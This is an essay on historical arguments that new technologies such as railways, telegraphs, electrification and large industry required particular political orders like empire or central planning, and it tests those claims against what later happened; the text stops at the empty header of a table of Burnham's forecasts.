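# Historical claims that new technology demanded a particular political order

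## What it means to say that a technology demands a political order

Since the early nineteenth century, writers have argued that some new technology left only one workable way to arrange political authority. Some Victorian writers held that railways and telegraphs had made large empires the only states with a future. After 1945, a number of scientists and politicians argued that the atomic bomb forced people to choose between world government and destruction. Some commentators now argue that artificial intelligence (AI) favours dictatorship over democracy.

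A political order is an arrangement of authority within a state or among states. Examples include democracy, dictatorship, empire and central planning, in which a public authority rather than market prices decides what an economy produces and who receives it. World government would be another, with an authority above all states that could make law and enforce it on them. Technological determinism is the more general view that technology is a main cause of how societies organise themselves, and that people have limited power to choose otherwise. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1980) described a naive form of this view, in which technology develops solely through its own internal dynamic and then shapes society without any other influence. The arguments about empires, bombs and AI do not depend on so strong a claim. Each concerns one technology and one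 political order, so a reader can check it against what happened.

### Three kinds of claim

A requirement claim is a claim that people cannot use a technology, or cannot survive it, without one particular political order. A tendency claim is the weaker claim that the technology makes one order more likely or easier to maintain. A possibility claim, the weakest of the three, is that a technology makes a previously unworkable order workable.

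The distinction between requirement and tendency follows Winner. He wrote that on some accounts a technology requires certain political relationships, much as a car requires wheels, as a practical rather than a logical necessity. On other accounts the technology is only "strongly compatible" with those relationships, and his example was solar power. Its advocates in the 1970s thought it suited a democratic and egalitarian society because local communities could build and run small systems themselves, but they did not claim that it needed a democracy to work.

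In a possibility claim, the dependence is reversed, and the political order needs the technology. In 1853 Lord Dalhousie, the Governor-General of India, recommended a railway network partly on military grounds. Sharma (2010), in *“Fire-Carriages” of the Raj*, quotes him as expecting railways to let the government concentrate its troops at any point to an extent that was then "physically impossible". Even if Dalhousie was entirely right, it would not follow that a country with railways needs an imperial government.

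Winner also separated conditions inside a technical system from conditions in the society around it. Friedrich Engels's argument that factories need strict authority, whoever owns them, was about conditions inside the factory. In his clearest case, the atomic bomb, Winner argued that any state that keeps such weapons needs a rigid and closed chain of command around them, whether the state is a democracy or a dictatorship. This is a requirement claim only about the people who handle the bomb. Winner worried that the habits of the chain of command might spread to the rest of society, and thought democracies had to work to prevent it. But a writer who says the bomb requires a particular political order for the whole country is making a second claim, which needs its own evidence.

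The argument for world government is different again. A bomb works in a world of separate states, but the argument's proponents doubted that people could go on living in such a world.

The kind of claim determines what counts as evidence against it. One lasting democracy with large factories is enough to refute the claim that large factories require dictatorship. The same democracy is only weak evidence against the claim that large factories make dictatorship more likely. To test that claim, a researcher would have to compare many countries with and without large factories and allow for their other differences. No number of democracies could refute the claim that factories make possible a kind of dictatorship that nobody could have run before. A writer who meets a counterexample can therefore switch from saying that a technology requires a political order to saying that it makes one more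 likely, and keep most of the rhetoric. It is also easy to make the opposite mistake and treat evidence that telegraphs helped empires as evidence that telegraphs needed them.

Claims that a technology requires a particular political order usually also depend on a goal, which the writer may not state. A ship at sea may need one captain and an obedient crew, as Plato thought, but Winner pointed out that a ship out of service at the dock needs only a caretaker. Someone who says that a railway or a power station "requires" central control may mean that it would stop without it, or only that it would run more slowly or cost more. In the second case, people might reasonably accept those drawbacks.

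### Four questions to ask of each claim

The same four questions apply to every argument of this type:

1. Was the technical premise right?
2. Did the political conclusion follow from it?
3. Which other orders did the argument rule out?
4. By what date should the result have appeared?

The first two questions distinguish failures that are easy to confuse. If the machine never did what the writer expected, the political half of the argument went untested. If the machine did do it and the political order still failed to appear, the writer was wrong to infer one from the other. The third question matters because saying that only one order will work means saying that all the others will fail, and writers often compare their favourite with a single bad alternative. The forecast needs a date because without one its defenders can always ask for more time.

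### A worked case: Marx on Indian railways

India's first passenger railway opened in 1853 and ran twenty miles from Bombay to Thana. In July of that year, Karl Marx predicted in *The Future Results of British Rule in India*, an article for the New-York Daily Tribune, that railways would bring modern industry to India and that industry would break up caste. Caste is a system of ranked hereditary groups whose members marry among themselves, and it historically tied each group to an occupation. It is a social hierarchy rather than a form of government, so this is a borderline case, but Marx treated it as politically important, calling the castes "decisive impediments to Indian progress and Indian power".

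Marx knew that British mill owners wanted railways only to get cotton and other raw materials out of India more cheaply, but he thought the railways would industrialise India anyway. A country with its own iron and coal could not maintain a huge railway network without the industries that met its daily needs, and machinery would spread from those industries to trades unconnected with railways. Modern industry would then dissolve the hereditary division of labour on which, in his view, caste rested. Both steps are requirement claims, because Marx held that railways could not be kept up without industry and that industry could not coexist with inherited occupations.

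The technical premise was half right. *Railways in Colonial India* (Bogart and Chaudhary 2012) describes a network that grew from 9,308 miles in 1880 to 24,752 in 1900 and was the fourth largest in the world by the early 1900s. The railways connected regional markets and raised incomes, and one estimate cited in the paper puts the saving in freight costs in 1900 at 9 percent of national income. But industry did not follow on anything like the scale Marx expected. Most of India's imported iron and steel came from Britain, manufacturing stayed small, and the urban share of the population was still close to its 1870 level of 10 percent well into the twentieth century.

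The reasoning failed for locomotives. According to Sharma, British firms sold India more than 14,000 of them between 1850 and 1940, while workshops in India built slightly more than 700. Indian workshops such as those at Lahore did only repair and assembly. So India could maintain railways across an immense country while importing most of the machinery. Roy (2014) notes that historians critical of colonial rule point to a "buy-British" bias in the purchase of engines and rolling stock. If they are right, a purchasing policy held back an industry that Marx thought would grow regardless of policy.

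Colonial India was a poor test of whether the political conclusion followed, since so little of the industry arrived, but the longer record helps. *Caste and Meritocracy in India* (Gupta, Munshi and Singh, 2026) reports figures from *A Division of Laborers* (Cassan, Keniston and Kleineberg, 2021) on the share of people who worked in their caste's traditional occupation. Among men the share fell from 48 percent in 1911 to 17 percent in 2011, and among women from 37 percent to about 8 percent. The hereditary division of labour weakened a great deal, as Marx said it would.

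Caste has persisted in India, and marriage between castes remains rare. *Caste, Class and Stratification in India*, a February 2026 paper by Deshpande, finds that only about 5 percent of Indians report such a marriage, a share that has not changed since the 1960s. In a national survey, about 30 percent of households admitted to practising untouchability, the illegal shunning of the lowest castes as polluting. Deshpande argues that marriage within the caste and untouchability reproduce the caste system, whereas Marx thought it rested on inherited work. B. R. Ambedkar, who was born into an untouchable caste and later chaired the committee that drafted India's constitution, wrote in 1936 that caste was a division of labourers and not merely of labour. On that view, people can change jobs without much changing the caste hierarchy, which is roughly what the figures show.

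Modern work sometimes even helped the upper castes. Gupta and colleagues think colonial modernisation may have widened the gaps between castes, because the new posts went to people with schooling. In Bengal in 1911, 64 percent of Brahman men could read, against under 3 percent of men in the Hari and Dom castes. The gaps in schooling and occupation have narrowed since the 1980s, which Gupta and colleagues attribute largely to reserved places in universities and government jobs, together with caste networks that helped members into new trades. Deshpande, however, finds that the gap in higher education has widened for the lowest groups. On either account, railways and factories explain only part of the change. *Did railways affect literacy?* (Chaudhary and Fenske, 2020) found that railways raised literacy in colonial India, particularly among men and in English, which supports a modest tendency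 claim about railways and social change.

Marx's argument ruled out an India with a great railway network and little industry, which is what the British left behind in 1947. It also ruled out an industrial India in which caste survived, which is what exists today. He was less definite about who would govern, writing that Indians would not enjoy the benefits until either workers had taken power in Britain or Indians had thrown off British rule.

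He gave no date for the end of caste, and said only that the "regeneration" of India as a whole would come at "a more or less remote period". A defender could have asked for patience in 1911, fifty-eight years after the article, and could ask for it again now. The requirement claim fails with any reasonable deadline. Only a tendency claim about the weakening of inherited occupations survives, and schools, quotas and general economic growth contributed to that change along with the railways.

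### The objection that societies choose their technologies

Marx had put the general idea more famously a few years earlier, when he wrote that the hand-mill produces a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill one of industrial capitalists. In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) accepted part of this claim. He thought that a technology of production imposes a certain kind of workforce and a certain kind of supervision. Steam-powered factories needed workers at one site, on a timetable that the machinery set. But the Soviet Union called itself socialist while its technical base resembled that of old-fashioned capitalism, and Heilbroner remarked that Marx would have been closer to the truth had he written "industrial manager". He could not say whether the computer would bring "the latter-day capitalist or the commissar", and was confident only that it would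 bring the technician and the bureaucrat. He called his position "soft determinism", a phrase he borrowed from William James.

The standard objection to determinism is that societies also choose and shape their technologies. EBSCO's *Technological determinism*, a reference article, gives the simplest version: what people want drives the development of a technology. Heilbroner had already conceded a fuller version. He accepted that some societies pursue invention and others do not, that rewards steer inventors towards some problems, and that a new machine has to suit the economy that receives it. Manufacture with interchangeable parts began in France and then independently in England, but did not become established in either country. It succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it and labour was expensive. He concluded that technology is a mediating factor that both acts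 on society and is acted on by it.

A case that Winner took from the historian Robert Ozanne shows how far the shaping can go. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II installed new moulding machines at his reaper works in Chicago, at an estimated cost of $500,000. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost than the old process, but McCormick had bought them to break the local union, and they let him replace the skilled workers who had organised it. After three years the union was destroyed and the company abandoned the machines. Someone who didn't know why he had bought them might have concluded that mechanisation itself destroys unions.

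The objection refutes naive determinism. It also weakens any requirement claim that treats one design, or one government's purchasing policy, as a fact about the technology, as the Indian locomotives show. It does not refute claims of the form "if you adopt this, you will need that", because the origin of a technology does not determine its effects. Winner thought that people have the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, and lose most of it once money, equipment and habits have built up around the early choices. Governments chose to build atomic bombs, but on his account they then had to keep them under a strict chain of command. And even if humanity as a whole could decline a weapon, a single state may not be able to if its rivals would adopt it.

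Critics also charge that determinist thinking is antidemocratic. Dotson (2015) treats this as well recognised among scholars of technology and studies how citizens come to believe that certain technologies are obligatory or unavoidable. The charge is serious, but it concerns the belief's effects, and a belief with bad effects can still be true. Heilbroner thought that whether determinism is true might depend on the period. He saw it as a problem of societies that had freed technical change while their means of controlling it were still rudimentary, and he thought it would remain one until the public had far more control over technology than it had in 1967.

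## Railways, steamships and telegraphs as arguments for empire

Before the railway, many European writers believed that free government could survive only in small countries. Montesquieu gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). In a large republic, he wrote, some men grow rich enough to think they can win glory by oppressing their fellow citizens, and people sacrifice the public good to private interests. In a small republic every citizen can see the public good, but a foreign army could easily destroy it. Montesquieu thought this dilemma would have driven everyone to live under one man's rule if people had not invented the confederate republic, in which several small states agree to form a larger one. His examples included Holland and the Swiss cantons.

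Edmund Burke argued in his *Speech on Conciliation with America* that distance limited Britain's control over its colonies. He gave the speech in the House of Commons in March 1775, a month before the American War of Independence began. With three thousand miles of ocean between Britain and the colonies, months passed between an order and its execution, and the lack of a quick explanation on one point could ruin a whole policy. Burke said that even despots faced this limit. The Ottoman sultan could not govern Egypt or Kurdistan as he governed Thrace, so he governed his borders loosely in order to govern them at all. Burke called this "the eternal law of extensive and detached empire" and urged Parliament to conciliate the Americans instead of trying to compel them.

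Montesquieu worried about how a state's size affects its citizens, while Burke worried about how long messages take to arrive. Faster ships solve only Burke's problem, and the Victorians who announced that steam had made the old rule obsolete were mostly answering him.

### Seeley and Greater Britain

The most influential announcement came from John Robert Seeley, a professor of history at Cambridge, in *The Expansion of England* (1883). The book sold 80,000 copies in two years (Parry, 2024, *John Robert Seeley, Liberalism and empire*) and helped inspire the Imperial Federation League, which campaigned from 1884 for a federal union of Britain and its settler colonies.

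Seeley called this union Greater Britain, a single state made up of the United Kingdom and the colonies where British emigrants had settled, chiefly Canada, Australia and New Zealand. He argued that no such state could have existed in the eighteenth century. Spain had kept its American colonies longer than Britain did because it ruled them despotically, which was workable at that distance. British colonists expected parliamentary government, but nobody thought it practical to bring their representatives across an ocean, and Burke had ridiculed the idea. In Seeley's view, steamships and telegraph cables had removed this obstacle a century later, leaving only details to settle.

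Seeley thought the new conditions made Greater Britain possible and also "almost necessary". The inventions that allowed vast political unions would leave states of the old size "unsafe, insignificant, second-rate". If the United States and Russia held together for another half century, they would dwarf France and Germany, and Britain too if it went on thinking of itself as a European state. Seeley was making both a possibility claim and something close to a requirement claim. The second depends on wanting Britain to remain a power of the first rank.

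Seeley excluded India. He thought a union of scattered peoples with nothing in common except the Queen would be artificial and a poor counterweight to the United States and Russia. The political scientist Daniel Deudney (2001), in *Greater Britain or Greater Synthesis?*, writes that Seeley assumed India would become independent. Parry gives a more conditional account, in which Seeley held that British power there would collapse at once if a national movement like Italy's arose, but saw no such movement in the early 1880s and thought it would be a crime for Britain to withdraw. Seeley gave little thought to the peoples the settlers had displaced and described their lands as comparatively empty.

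Seeley's main evidence was the United States, which had settled a continent while staying united and keeping its elections. This is weaker evidence for the power of steam than it seems, because the Union already had twenty-four states in 1830, the year its first passenger railways opened. California became a state in 1850, eleven years before the telegraph reached it from the east and nineteen before the railway did. Americans had built a large free country with horses, sailing ships and a federal constitution, which was more or less Montesquieu's own remedy. Seeley gave federalism some of the credit, but if federalism was enough, Britain's problem in 1776 may have been its unwillingness to share power rather than its lack of steam transport. His defenders can reply that the Union nearly broke apart in 1861, and that railways and telegraphs helped the North hold it together. That supports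 the claim that the new machines made large free states easier to maintain, but doesn't show that they made such states possible.

### Mackinder on land power

Halford Mackinder, a geographer who directed the London School of Economics, also wanted a Greater Britain. He expected technology to overcome climate as well as distance and fill the empty interiors of Canada and Australia with people and industry. In January 1904, however, he gave the Royal Geographical Society a much less comforting account of what railways would do.

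Mackinder (1904), in *The Geographical Pivot of History*, began with the rivers of inner Eurasia, which across some nine million square miles drain into salt lakes or the frozen Arctic, so ships cannot enter from the open sea. For a thousand years, horsemen from the region's grasslands had raided the settled lands around it. Then European sailors found the route round the Cape to India, and ocean transport gave the advantage to the coastal states. Steamships and the Suez Canal at first increased that advantage, because the early railways mostly carried goods to and from ports.

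Mackinder thought that transcontinental railways would reverse sea power's advantage over land power. He expected the greatest effect on the steppe, where builders lacked the timber and stone for roads and the train could replace the horse directly. Goods sent by sea also had to be handled four times, at the factory, the two ports and the inland warehouse, while a railway wagon could run straight from the factory to the warehouse. Russia already had an unbroken line of 6,000 miles from its German border to Vladivostok. Mackinder conceded that it was single and precarious, but predicted that the century would "not be old before all Asia is covered with railways" and that a vast economy would then develop beyond the reach of ocean trade.

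Halford Mackinder argued that Russia might come to rule the world, but was not bound to. The state that held inner Eurasia, which he called the "pivot area", would first have to expand over the surrounding lands and use their combined resources to build a fleet. "The empire of the world would then be in sight", he said, and an alliance between Germany and Russia might bring this about. The maritime powers could prevent it by supporting armies in coastal bridgeheads such as France, Italy and Korea. He held that people initiate events but nature largely controls them. His argument is therefore a claim about which empire would tend to have the advantage, together with a conditional forecast.

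### Wells's regional unions

H. G. Wells debated these questions with Mackinder at the Coefficients, a discussion group that Beatrice and Sidney Webb organised in Edwardian London. He agreed that fast transport was making existing states too small, but he proposed different borders. In *Anticipations*, published at the start of the century, he considered several movements for larger unions and judged that three had good prospects. One would join the English-speaking peoples, centred on the urban region growing between Chicago and the Atlantic. Another would unite western Europe, and a third eastern Asia. He saw these unions as stages on the way to a world state.

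Wells expected naval and commercial leadership to pass from Britain to the United States within two or three decades. He predicted that Germany would try to dominate Europe, and that a series of wars by land and sea would shatter or badly weaken its empire. Europe would then unite by consent, on what he called "Swiss conceptions, a civilized republicanism", and the new union would be increasingly dominant on the continent as the twentieth century closed. He thought Russia would stagnate, and that a great Slavonic power was unlikely to exist at the start of the twenty-first century.

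Mackinder and Wells drew different conclusions from the same railways and steamships. Mackinder saw a future for a Eurasian land empire, while Wells saw one for a confederation of Europeans and a union across the Atlantic. That two well-informed men disagreed suggests the technology did not require one particular political order.

### What happened

Imperial federation never came about. The Imperial Federation League broke up in 1893. When Joseph Chamberlain, the colonial secretary, proposed a council of the empire at a conference in 1897, most of the colonial premiers preferred to leave things as they were. In 1914 Britain's declaration of war committed the whole empire. The Statute of Westminster recognised the self-governing dominions as Britain's legislative equals in 1931, and in 1939 Canada waited a week before declaring war for itself. Australia and New Zealand signed a security treaty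 with the United States, without Britain, in 1951.

Seeley's forecast that the United States and Russia would reduce France and Germany to second-rank powers did much better. Unlike most writers of this kind, he gave a date, fifty years from 1883. In 1933 the United States had the world's largest economy but a small army, and the Soviet Union was in the middle of a famine. Eight years later German troops reached the outskirts of Moscow. But by 1945, about twelve years later than Seeley predicted, the United States and the Soviet Union had reduced France and Germany to the second rank, and Britain had joined them there.

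The forecast also depended on both countries holding together. Russia's empire broke up in 1917. The Bolsheviks reassembled most of it, and it broke up again into fifteen states in 1991. Germany now has a larger economy than Russia at market exchange rates. Seeley had noticed that Russia's many peoples and religions were a weakness, and for that reason ranked it well below a future Greater Britain. So the record supports him on the United States, and on Russia for about half a century.

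Two weeks after Mackinder's lecture, Japan attacked the Russian fleet at Port Arthur. Russia lost the war, in part because its single railway could not carry men and supplies to Manchuria fast enough. That railway was unfinished, so the defeat is only weak evidence against Mackinder's argument, but later history is stronger evidence against it. Asia never acquired the dense inland rail network he expected, and no great economy grew up out of reach of the ocean. Ships still carry around four fifths of world trade by volume, including much of Russia's grain and oil. Germany and the Soviet Union did come to terms in 1939, but Germany invaded less than two years later. After 1945 the Soviet Union held the pivot area and eastern Europe, with China as an ally for a time, and still fell far short of world empire. Mackinder's one success here is that American forces in western Europe and South Korea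 did roughly the job he had assigned to the bridgeheads.

Wells's most accurate forecast was about Europe. Two wars destroyed the German empire and then Hitler's, and by the end of the century fifteen countries had voluntarily joined the European Union. The Union was looser than a federation, and it owed a good deal to the wars, American support and fear of the Soviet Union, so it isn't clear how much railways contributed. Wells was also right that naval leadership would pass across the Atlantic. Britain accepted parity with the American navy at Washington in 1922, though it kept the larger merchant fleet until the Second World War. Eastern Asia did not unite. His forecast about Russia was wrong for most of the century and looks respectable only because he chose a late date.

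Wells's prediction of an English-speaking union is harder to judge. Deudney describes it as an association stronger than an alliance and weaker than a state, and the long partnership of Britain, Canada and the United States comes fairly close to that. But Wells had written of a federation with a federal government and a common fleet, and no such government exists. In the late 1940s a campaign for an Atlantic union attracted a former justice of the US Supreme Court and several European foreign ministers, but its supporters got NATO, a military alliance of separate states.

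### Why distance survived

Deudney argues that Seeley and Mackinder exaggerated how far technology could overcome geography. The first of the two mistakes he identifies concerned climate. Mackinder's Greater Britain needed Canada and Australia to become populous industrial countries, but cold and drought prevented this. Deudney thinks Mackinder made the same mistake about inner Eurasia, where poor conditions for farming and cities meant fewer people and less industry than Mackinder had imagined.

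Deudney also argues that "neighbours are still neighbours". Steam and electricity shortened every distance, including those between the colonies and countries other than Britain. Seeley compared the ocean to the canals of Venice, but it linked the colonies to those other countries too. Australia and New Zealand feared Japan and disliked the alliance that Britain signed with it in 1902. Canadians thought Britain gave way to the United States at their expense, and 90 percent of them live within a hundred miles of the American border. Britain itself lay a few miles from Europe, and Germany was the rival that nearly ruined it. Trade did not hold the empire together either, since more than 60 percent of British exports between 1800 and 1900 went to countries outside it.

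Railways and telegraphs helped to build large self-governing federations, as Seeley said they could, but they bound neighbouring colonies to one another more tightly than to Britain. British Columbia joined Canada in 1871 on the promise of a railway to the Pacific, which the Canadian Pacific company completed in 1885. The Australian colonies federated in 1901, while New Zealand, more than a thousand miles away by sea, stayed out. The countries formed in this way were big enough to manage without Britain.

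The argument from climate is more doubtful. In 1881 Canada and Australia together had about a fifth as many people as the United Kingdom, but now they have about as many. With New Zealand, the three countries have some 145 million people, close to Russia's population, and an economy around three times the size of Russia's. A Greater Britain would have been a considerable power, ranking about where Seeley placed it. Climate kept Canada and Australia from rivalling the United States, but a small population is a weak reason to refuse to join a federation.

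Distance alone did not rule out union either. Hawaii, over two thousand miles from the American mainland, became a state in 1959, and voters in Réunion, in the Indian Ocean, elect members of the French parliament. Both are small places that a larger country had already absorbed, so they don't prove that Australia would have accepted the same terms. They do suggest that politics mattered. Colonial governments wanted to set their own tariffs, and British voters wanted cheap imported food. Deudney says that nobody fully tried the programme, so it is hard to be sure that geography would have defeated it. He also treats its failure as confirmation that material conditions, in this case geography, govern politics. If its success would have confirmed the same theory by showing the effect of technology, no outcome could have counted against the theory.

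Deudney himself predicted in 2001 that if Europe ever formed a true political union, Britain could probably not stay outside it for long, because nearness would outweigh ties of language and culture. The European Union has not become a state, so the forecast is technically untested. But Britain, which was already a member when he wrote, left in 2020, the opposite of what his argument implied. Nearness still influences Britain's trade, with roughly two fifths of its exports going to the Union, but it has had much less influence on where the British chose to put political authority.

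### Why conquest was cheap and rule was not

The settler colonies were a special case, and most of the people in the European empires were not settlers. In *The Tools of Empire* (1981), the historian Daniel Headrick asked how a few European countries took over so much of Asia and Africa, whereas historians before him had concentrated on why Europeans wanted colonies. He argued that new tools had made conquest so cheap that even a weak motive was enough.

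Different inventions mattered at different stages. Steamboats carried guns up rivers that sailing ships could not enter. Quinine protected Europeans against malaria. About a third of the Europeans on a British expedition up the Niger in 1841 died, but none died on an 1854 expedition whose members took quinine regularly. Breech-loading rifles and machine guns then made the fighting one-sided. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army killed about 11,000 men and lost fewer than fifty. Steamships, cables and railways let governments supply and direct the territories they had taken. In the 1830s a letter from Britain took five to eight months to reach India, but by the 1870s a telegram could bring an answer the same day. Headrick cites estimates that Europeans and their descendants controlled 35 percent of the world's land in 1800 and 84 percent in 1914.

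Most of the overseas empires were gone by the mid-1960s, although transport and communications had kept improving. Headrick's later book *Power over Peoples* (2010) helps explain why. A technical advantage worked in some environments and not others, and it lasted only as long as the other side lacked the tools. Ethiopia's emperor Menelik II bought many modern rifles, and his army destroyed an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. By the second half of the twentieth century, cheap firearms were available almost everywhere, and French and American forces could not subdue Algeria or Vietnam despite their aircraft and heavy weapons.

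Conquering a territory requires winning a few battles, but ruling it requires people to pay taxes and obey officials year after year. Indian railways did move troops, as Lord Dalhousie had hoped, but they also carried newspapers, and delegates to the Indian National Congress, which met in a different city nearly every year from 1885. Gandhi toured the country by train. The railways that were supposed to secure British control helped the growth of the national movement whose absence Seeley had noted, and India became independent in 1947. Headrick's evidence supports the strong claim that these tools made it possible for small forces to conquer large territories. It does not support the claim that the tools required empires or would preserve them.

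### How many countries should there be?

Seeley assumed that cheaper communication would always favour larger states. *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997), by the economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore, models a trade-off he left out. Large countries cost less to run per person because more taxpayers share the cost of one government, but they also contain more people who live far from the government or disagree with it.

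The model represents the world as a line of length 1, with people spread evenly along it. *N* is the number of countries, all the same size, each with its government at the midpoint. The value that a citizen gets from a government located exactly where he or she lives is *g*, and *a* is the fraction of that value lost per unit of distance. Each government costs *k* to run, whatever the size of the country. Since a country has length 1/*N*, its citizens live on average 1/(4*N*) from their government. The best number of countries is the one that minimises the combined cost of distance and government:

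*ga*/(4*N*) + *kN*

Adding a country reduces the first term and increases the second. Setting the derivative with respect to *N* to zero gives *ga*/(4*N*²) = *k*, and therefore

*N* = ½√(*ga*/*k*)

Suppose that the cost of distance, *ga*, is 400 times *k*, the cost of being a separate country. The best number of countries is half the square root of that ratio, or 10. If railways and telegraphs cut *ga* to a quarter, the ratio falls to 100 and the best number of countries to 5, as Seeley would have expected. But if open trade also cuts *k* to a quarter, the ratio returns to 400 and the number of countries to 10. Treating trade as a cut in *k* simplifies the economists' account, in which a small country that can sell abroad no longer needs a large home market. On either account, steamships can make distant provinces easier to govern while also making independence cheaper.

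"Distance" in the model covers differences of opinion as well as miles. A telegraph cable carries messages to Wellington faster, but it doesn't make New Zealanders agree with them. The formula gives the number of countries an impartial planner would choose. Alesina and Spolaore found that voters would choose more, because people near a border pay the same taxes as everyone else but get less from the government, which gives them a reason to break away. With *ga*/*k* at 400, the voting version gives about 14 countries instead of 10. Seeley wanted a large democratic state, but democracy makes large states harder to keep together.

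The number of independent states fell during much of the nineteenth century, as Germany and Italy absorbed dozens of small ones. It then rose from about 74 just after the Second World War to more than 190 by the end of the twentieth century. World trade expanded enormously after 1945, which fits the model. But trade also grew quickly in the decades before 1914, when empires were taking over independent states, which fits the model poorly. Nationalism and the exhaustion of the colonial powers also explain much of the increase after 1945, so the count cannot show that trade was the main cause.

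Slovenia, Slovakia, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania all left larger countries between 1990 and 1993, and all five joined both NATO and the European Union in 2004. Each has between one and six million people but belongs to a market of several hundred million and to a powerful alliance. Seeley had argued that small states must join a vast political union or become unsafe and insignificant. He did not consider that they might obtain trade and protection by treaty and still govern themselves.

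## Large industry as an argument for central command

Seeley and Mackinder argued from railways to the size of states. Other writers argued from railways, steam-powered mills and power stations to a conclusion about who should run the economy inside a state. Their reasoning usually went like this:

1. In large industry, machines and workers depend on one another, so a stoppage in one place soon halts work elsewhere.
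2. Somebody therefore has to coordinate the work.
3. Coordination needs authority, because everyone has to keep to the same decisions.
4. A national economy is interdependent in the same way as a factory.
5. A single authority must therefore direct the whole economy.

The argument jumps from the factory to the state at step 4. The departments of a cotton mill don't buy thread from one another, so a manager has to decide how much each one makes. But mills, mines and railways are separate businesses, which can sign contracts, charge prices and agree on standards. The railway companies of the United States and Canada each had a strict hierarchy, but none of them commanded the others. In November 1883 they agreed to replace dozens of local times with a handful of time zones, which Congress did not write into law until 1918.

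### From the factory to the state

Engels made the classic argument about the factory in *On Authority* (1872), a reply to anarchists who wanted to abolish authority altogether. He defined authority as the imposition of another's will on ours, and asked readers to suppose that the workers already owned the mills. Cotton would still pass through at least six operations, mostly in different rooms, before it became thread. Steam drove the machines, so everyone would still have to keep the same hours. Railway workers would have to keep exact times to prevent accidents, and on a ship in danger everyone's life would depend on instant obedience to one person. Engels concluded that abolishing authority in large industry would mean abolishing the industry and going back to the spinning wheel.

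Engels defined authority so broadly that it includes a majority vote. He said that a delegate could settle questions in each branch of the mill, or the workers could vote on them if possible. A committee could run the railway, and only the ship needed a single commander. He therefore showed that people who share machinery have to keep to common decisions, which a democratic cooperative can do. He did not extend the argument to the state, which he expected to lose its political character after the revolution and shrink to simple administration.

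Marx and Engels did not quite agree even about the factory. As Winner points out, Marx argued in *Capital* that modern machinery removed the technical reason for tying each worker to one task for life, but that capitalists kept the arrangement anyway. The best evidence for Engels's side, which Winner also discusses, comes from the historian Alfred Chandler. In *The Visible Hand* (1977), Chandler showed that small family firms could not run trains safely over long distances, and that American railways created the country's first large administrative hierarchies to do so. Winner mentions car assembly teams in Sweden and worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia as possible alternatives, but leaves the question open. Even if Chandler is entirely right, his evidence does not show that large industry requires central political command, because the railways were rival private companies in a country that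 held elections.

In *The State and Revolution*, written in the summer of 1917, Lenin took a step that Engels had avoided and proposed organising the whole economy "on the lines of the postal service". Workers would elect the officials, could dismiss them at any time and would pay them no more than a workman's wage. He thought this was practical because factories, railways, telephones and the post had reduced most administration to registering, filing and checking, so anyone who could read and do basic arithmetic could take a turn. Society would become "a single office and a single factory", although Lenin called this factory discipline a necessary step and not the ultimate goal.

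The post office is a poor model for an economy. It provides one kind of service, and its managers never have to decide whether the country needs more steel or more shoes. Choosing what a factory should make next is much harder than recording what it has made, which takes only simple arithmetic. Hayek later argued that the facts a planner would need are scattered among millions of people.

In *The Immediate Tasks of the Soviet Government* (April 1918), Lenin wrote that large-scale machine industry "calls for absolute and strict unity of will", and that thousands must therefore subordinate their will to the will of one. He was defending a decree that gave individual railway executives dictatorial powers. He thought the leader could be as mild as an orchestra conductor if the workers had perfect discipline, but that leadership might have to take the form of a dictatorship if they did not.

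The machinery had not changed since the previous summer. Russia was short of food and fuel, and Lenin complained of sabotage and bribery on the railways. By his own account, the workers' discipline, not the locomotives, determined whether they needed a leader like an orchestra conductor or a dictator. He argued for dictatorship over the whole country on different grounds, that the former owners would resist and that a revolution brings civil war and disorder. Someone could reject both arguments and still accept everything he wrote about running trains.

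Electrification gave Lenin a technology that seemed to fit a national plan better. In *Communism is Soviet Power + Electrification of the Whole Country*, Lenin (1920) told a congress of soviets that engineers and agronomists would now join the politicians on the platform, and that politics would recede. In a passage that The Militant has reprinted, he argued that only electricity could support modern large-scale production, and that without it Russia would remain a country of small peasant farms. His working notes, which Wikirouge has published online as *Notes on Electrification*, list maximum centralisation and a "general integrated plan" under the significance of electrification.

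The argument is partly right, because the operators of a power grid have to match supply to demand from second to second, and all the generators on it have to turn in step. But the operators don't need to decide what factories do with the electricity. In the early 1930s the United States, where private companies owned most of the power stations, generated several times as much electricity as the Soviet Union. Those companies had neglected the countryside, and only about one American farm in ten had electricity until the federal government began lending money for rural lines. This neglect made a good case for public help, but not for a single plan for the economy. Today more than two dozen countries between Portugal and Turkey share one synchronised grid without a common government.

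### Engineers and managers as rulers

In the United States, the economist Thorstein Veblen made a similar argument for putting engineers in charge instead of a party. He argued in *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921) that industry had become one interlocking mechanical process, which only technicians understood. He said the financiers and absentee owners who controlled it held output below what the machines could produce in order to keep prices up, which he called sabotage. He sketched a "soviet of technicians" that would allocate materials, power and labour across the country, and which could take control because industry would stop if the engineers stopped work. He did not expect American engineers to try it soon.

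Howard Scott, who had known Veblen in New York, took the idea further. In 1932 he and a group of engineers at Columbia University publicised a programme called Technocracy, which became a national craze that winter, when roughly a quarter of American workers had no job. The technocrats thought that machines now produced so much with so little labour that an economy based on prices and wages was bound to collapse. They wanted engineers to run the industry of North America as one unit. In place of money, each adult would receive an equal allowance of energy certificates, to be exchanged for products according to the energy used to make them.

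Energy is a bad measure of what society gives up to make a product. A surgeon's operation may use less energy than a load of bricks, but surgeons are much scarcer than bricklayers, and a price in energy units does not reflect this. The technocrats were also wrong about employment. More people had jobs in the United States in 1950 than in 1929, although the country had far more machinery and still used prices and wages. The craze ended within months, after Columbia distanced itself from Scott and reporters found that he had exaggerated his engineering credentials.

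Veblen and Scott recommended rule by experts, but James Burnham thought it was coming whether people wanted it or not. Burnham, an American philosopher and former Trotskyist, argued in *The Managerial Revolution* (1941) that modern production needs people who can direct and combine complicated technical processes, that the owners of capital no longer did this work, and that the people who did would become the new ruling class. According to Orwell's summary in *Second Thoughts on James Burnham* (1946), Burnham expected the state to abolish private property without sharing it out. Executives, technicians, bureaucrats and soldiers would rule over a mass of "semi-slaves", and three super-states, centred on Germany, Japan and the United States, would fight over the rest of the world.

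Burnham made unusually specific forecasts, and Orwell went through his books and articles to date them:

| When Burnham wrote | Forecast | What was happening then | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
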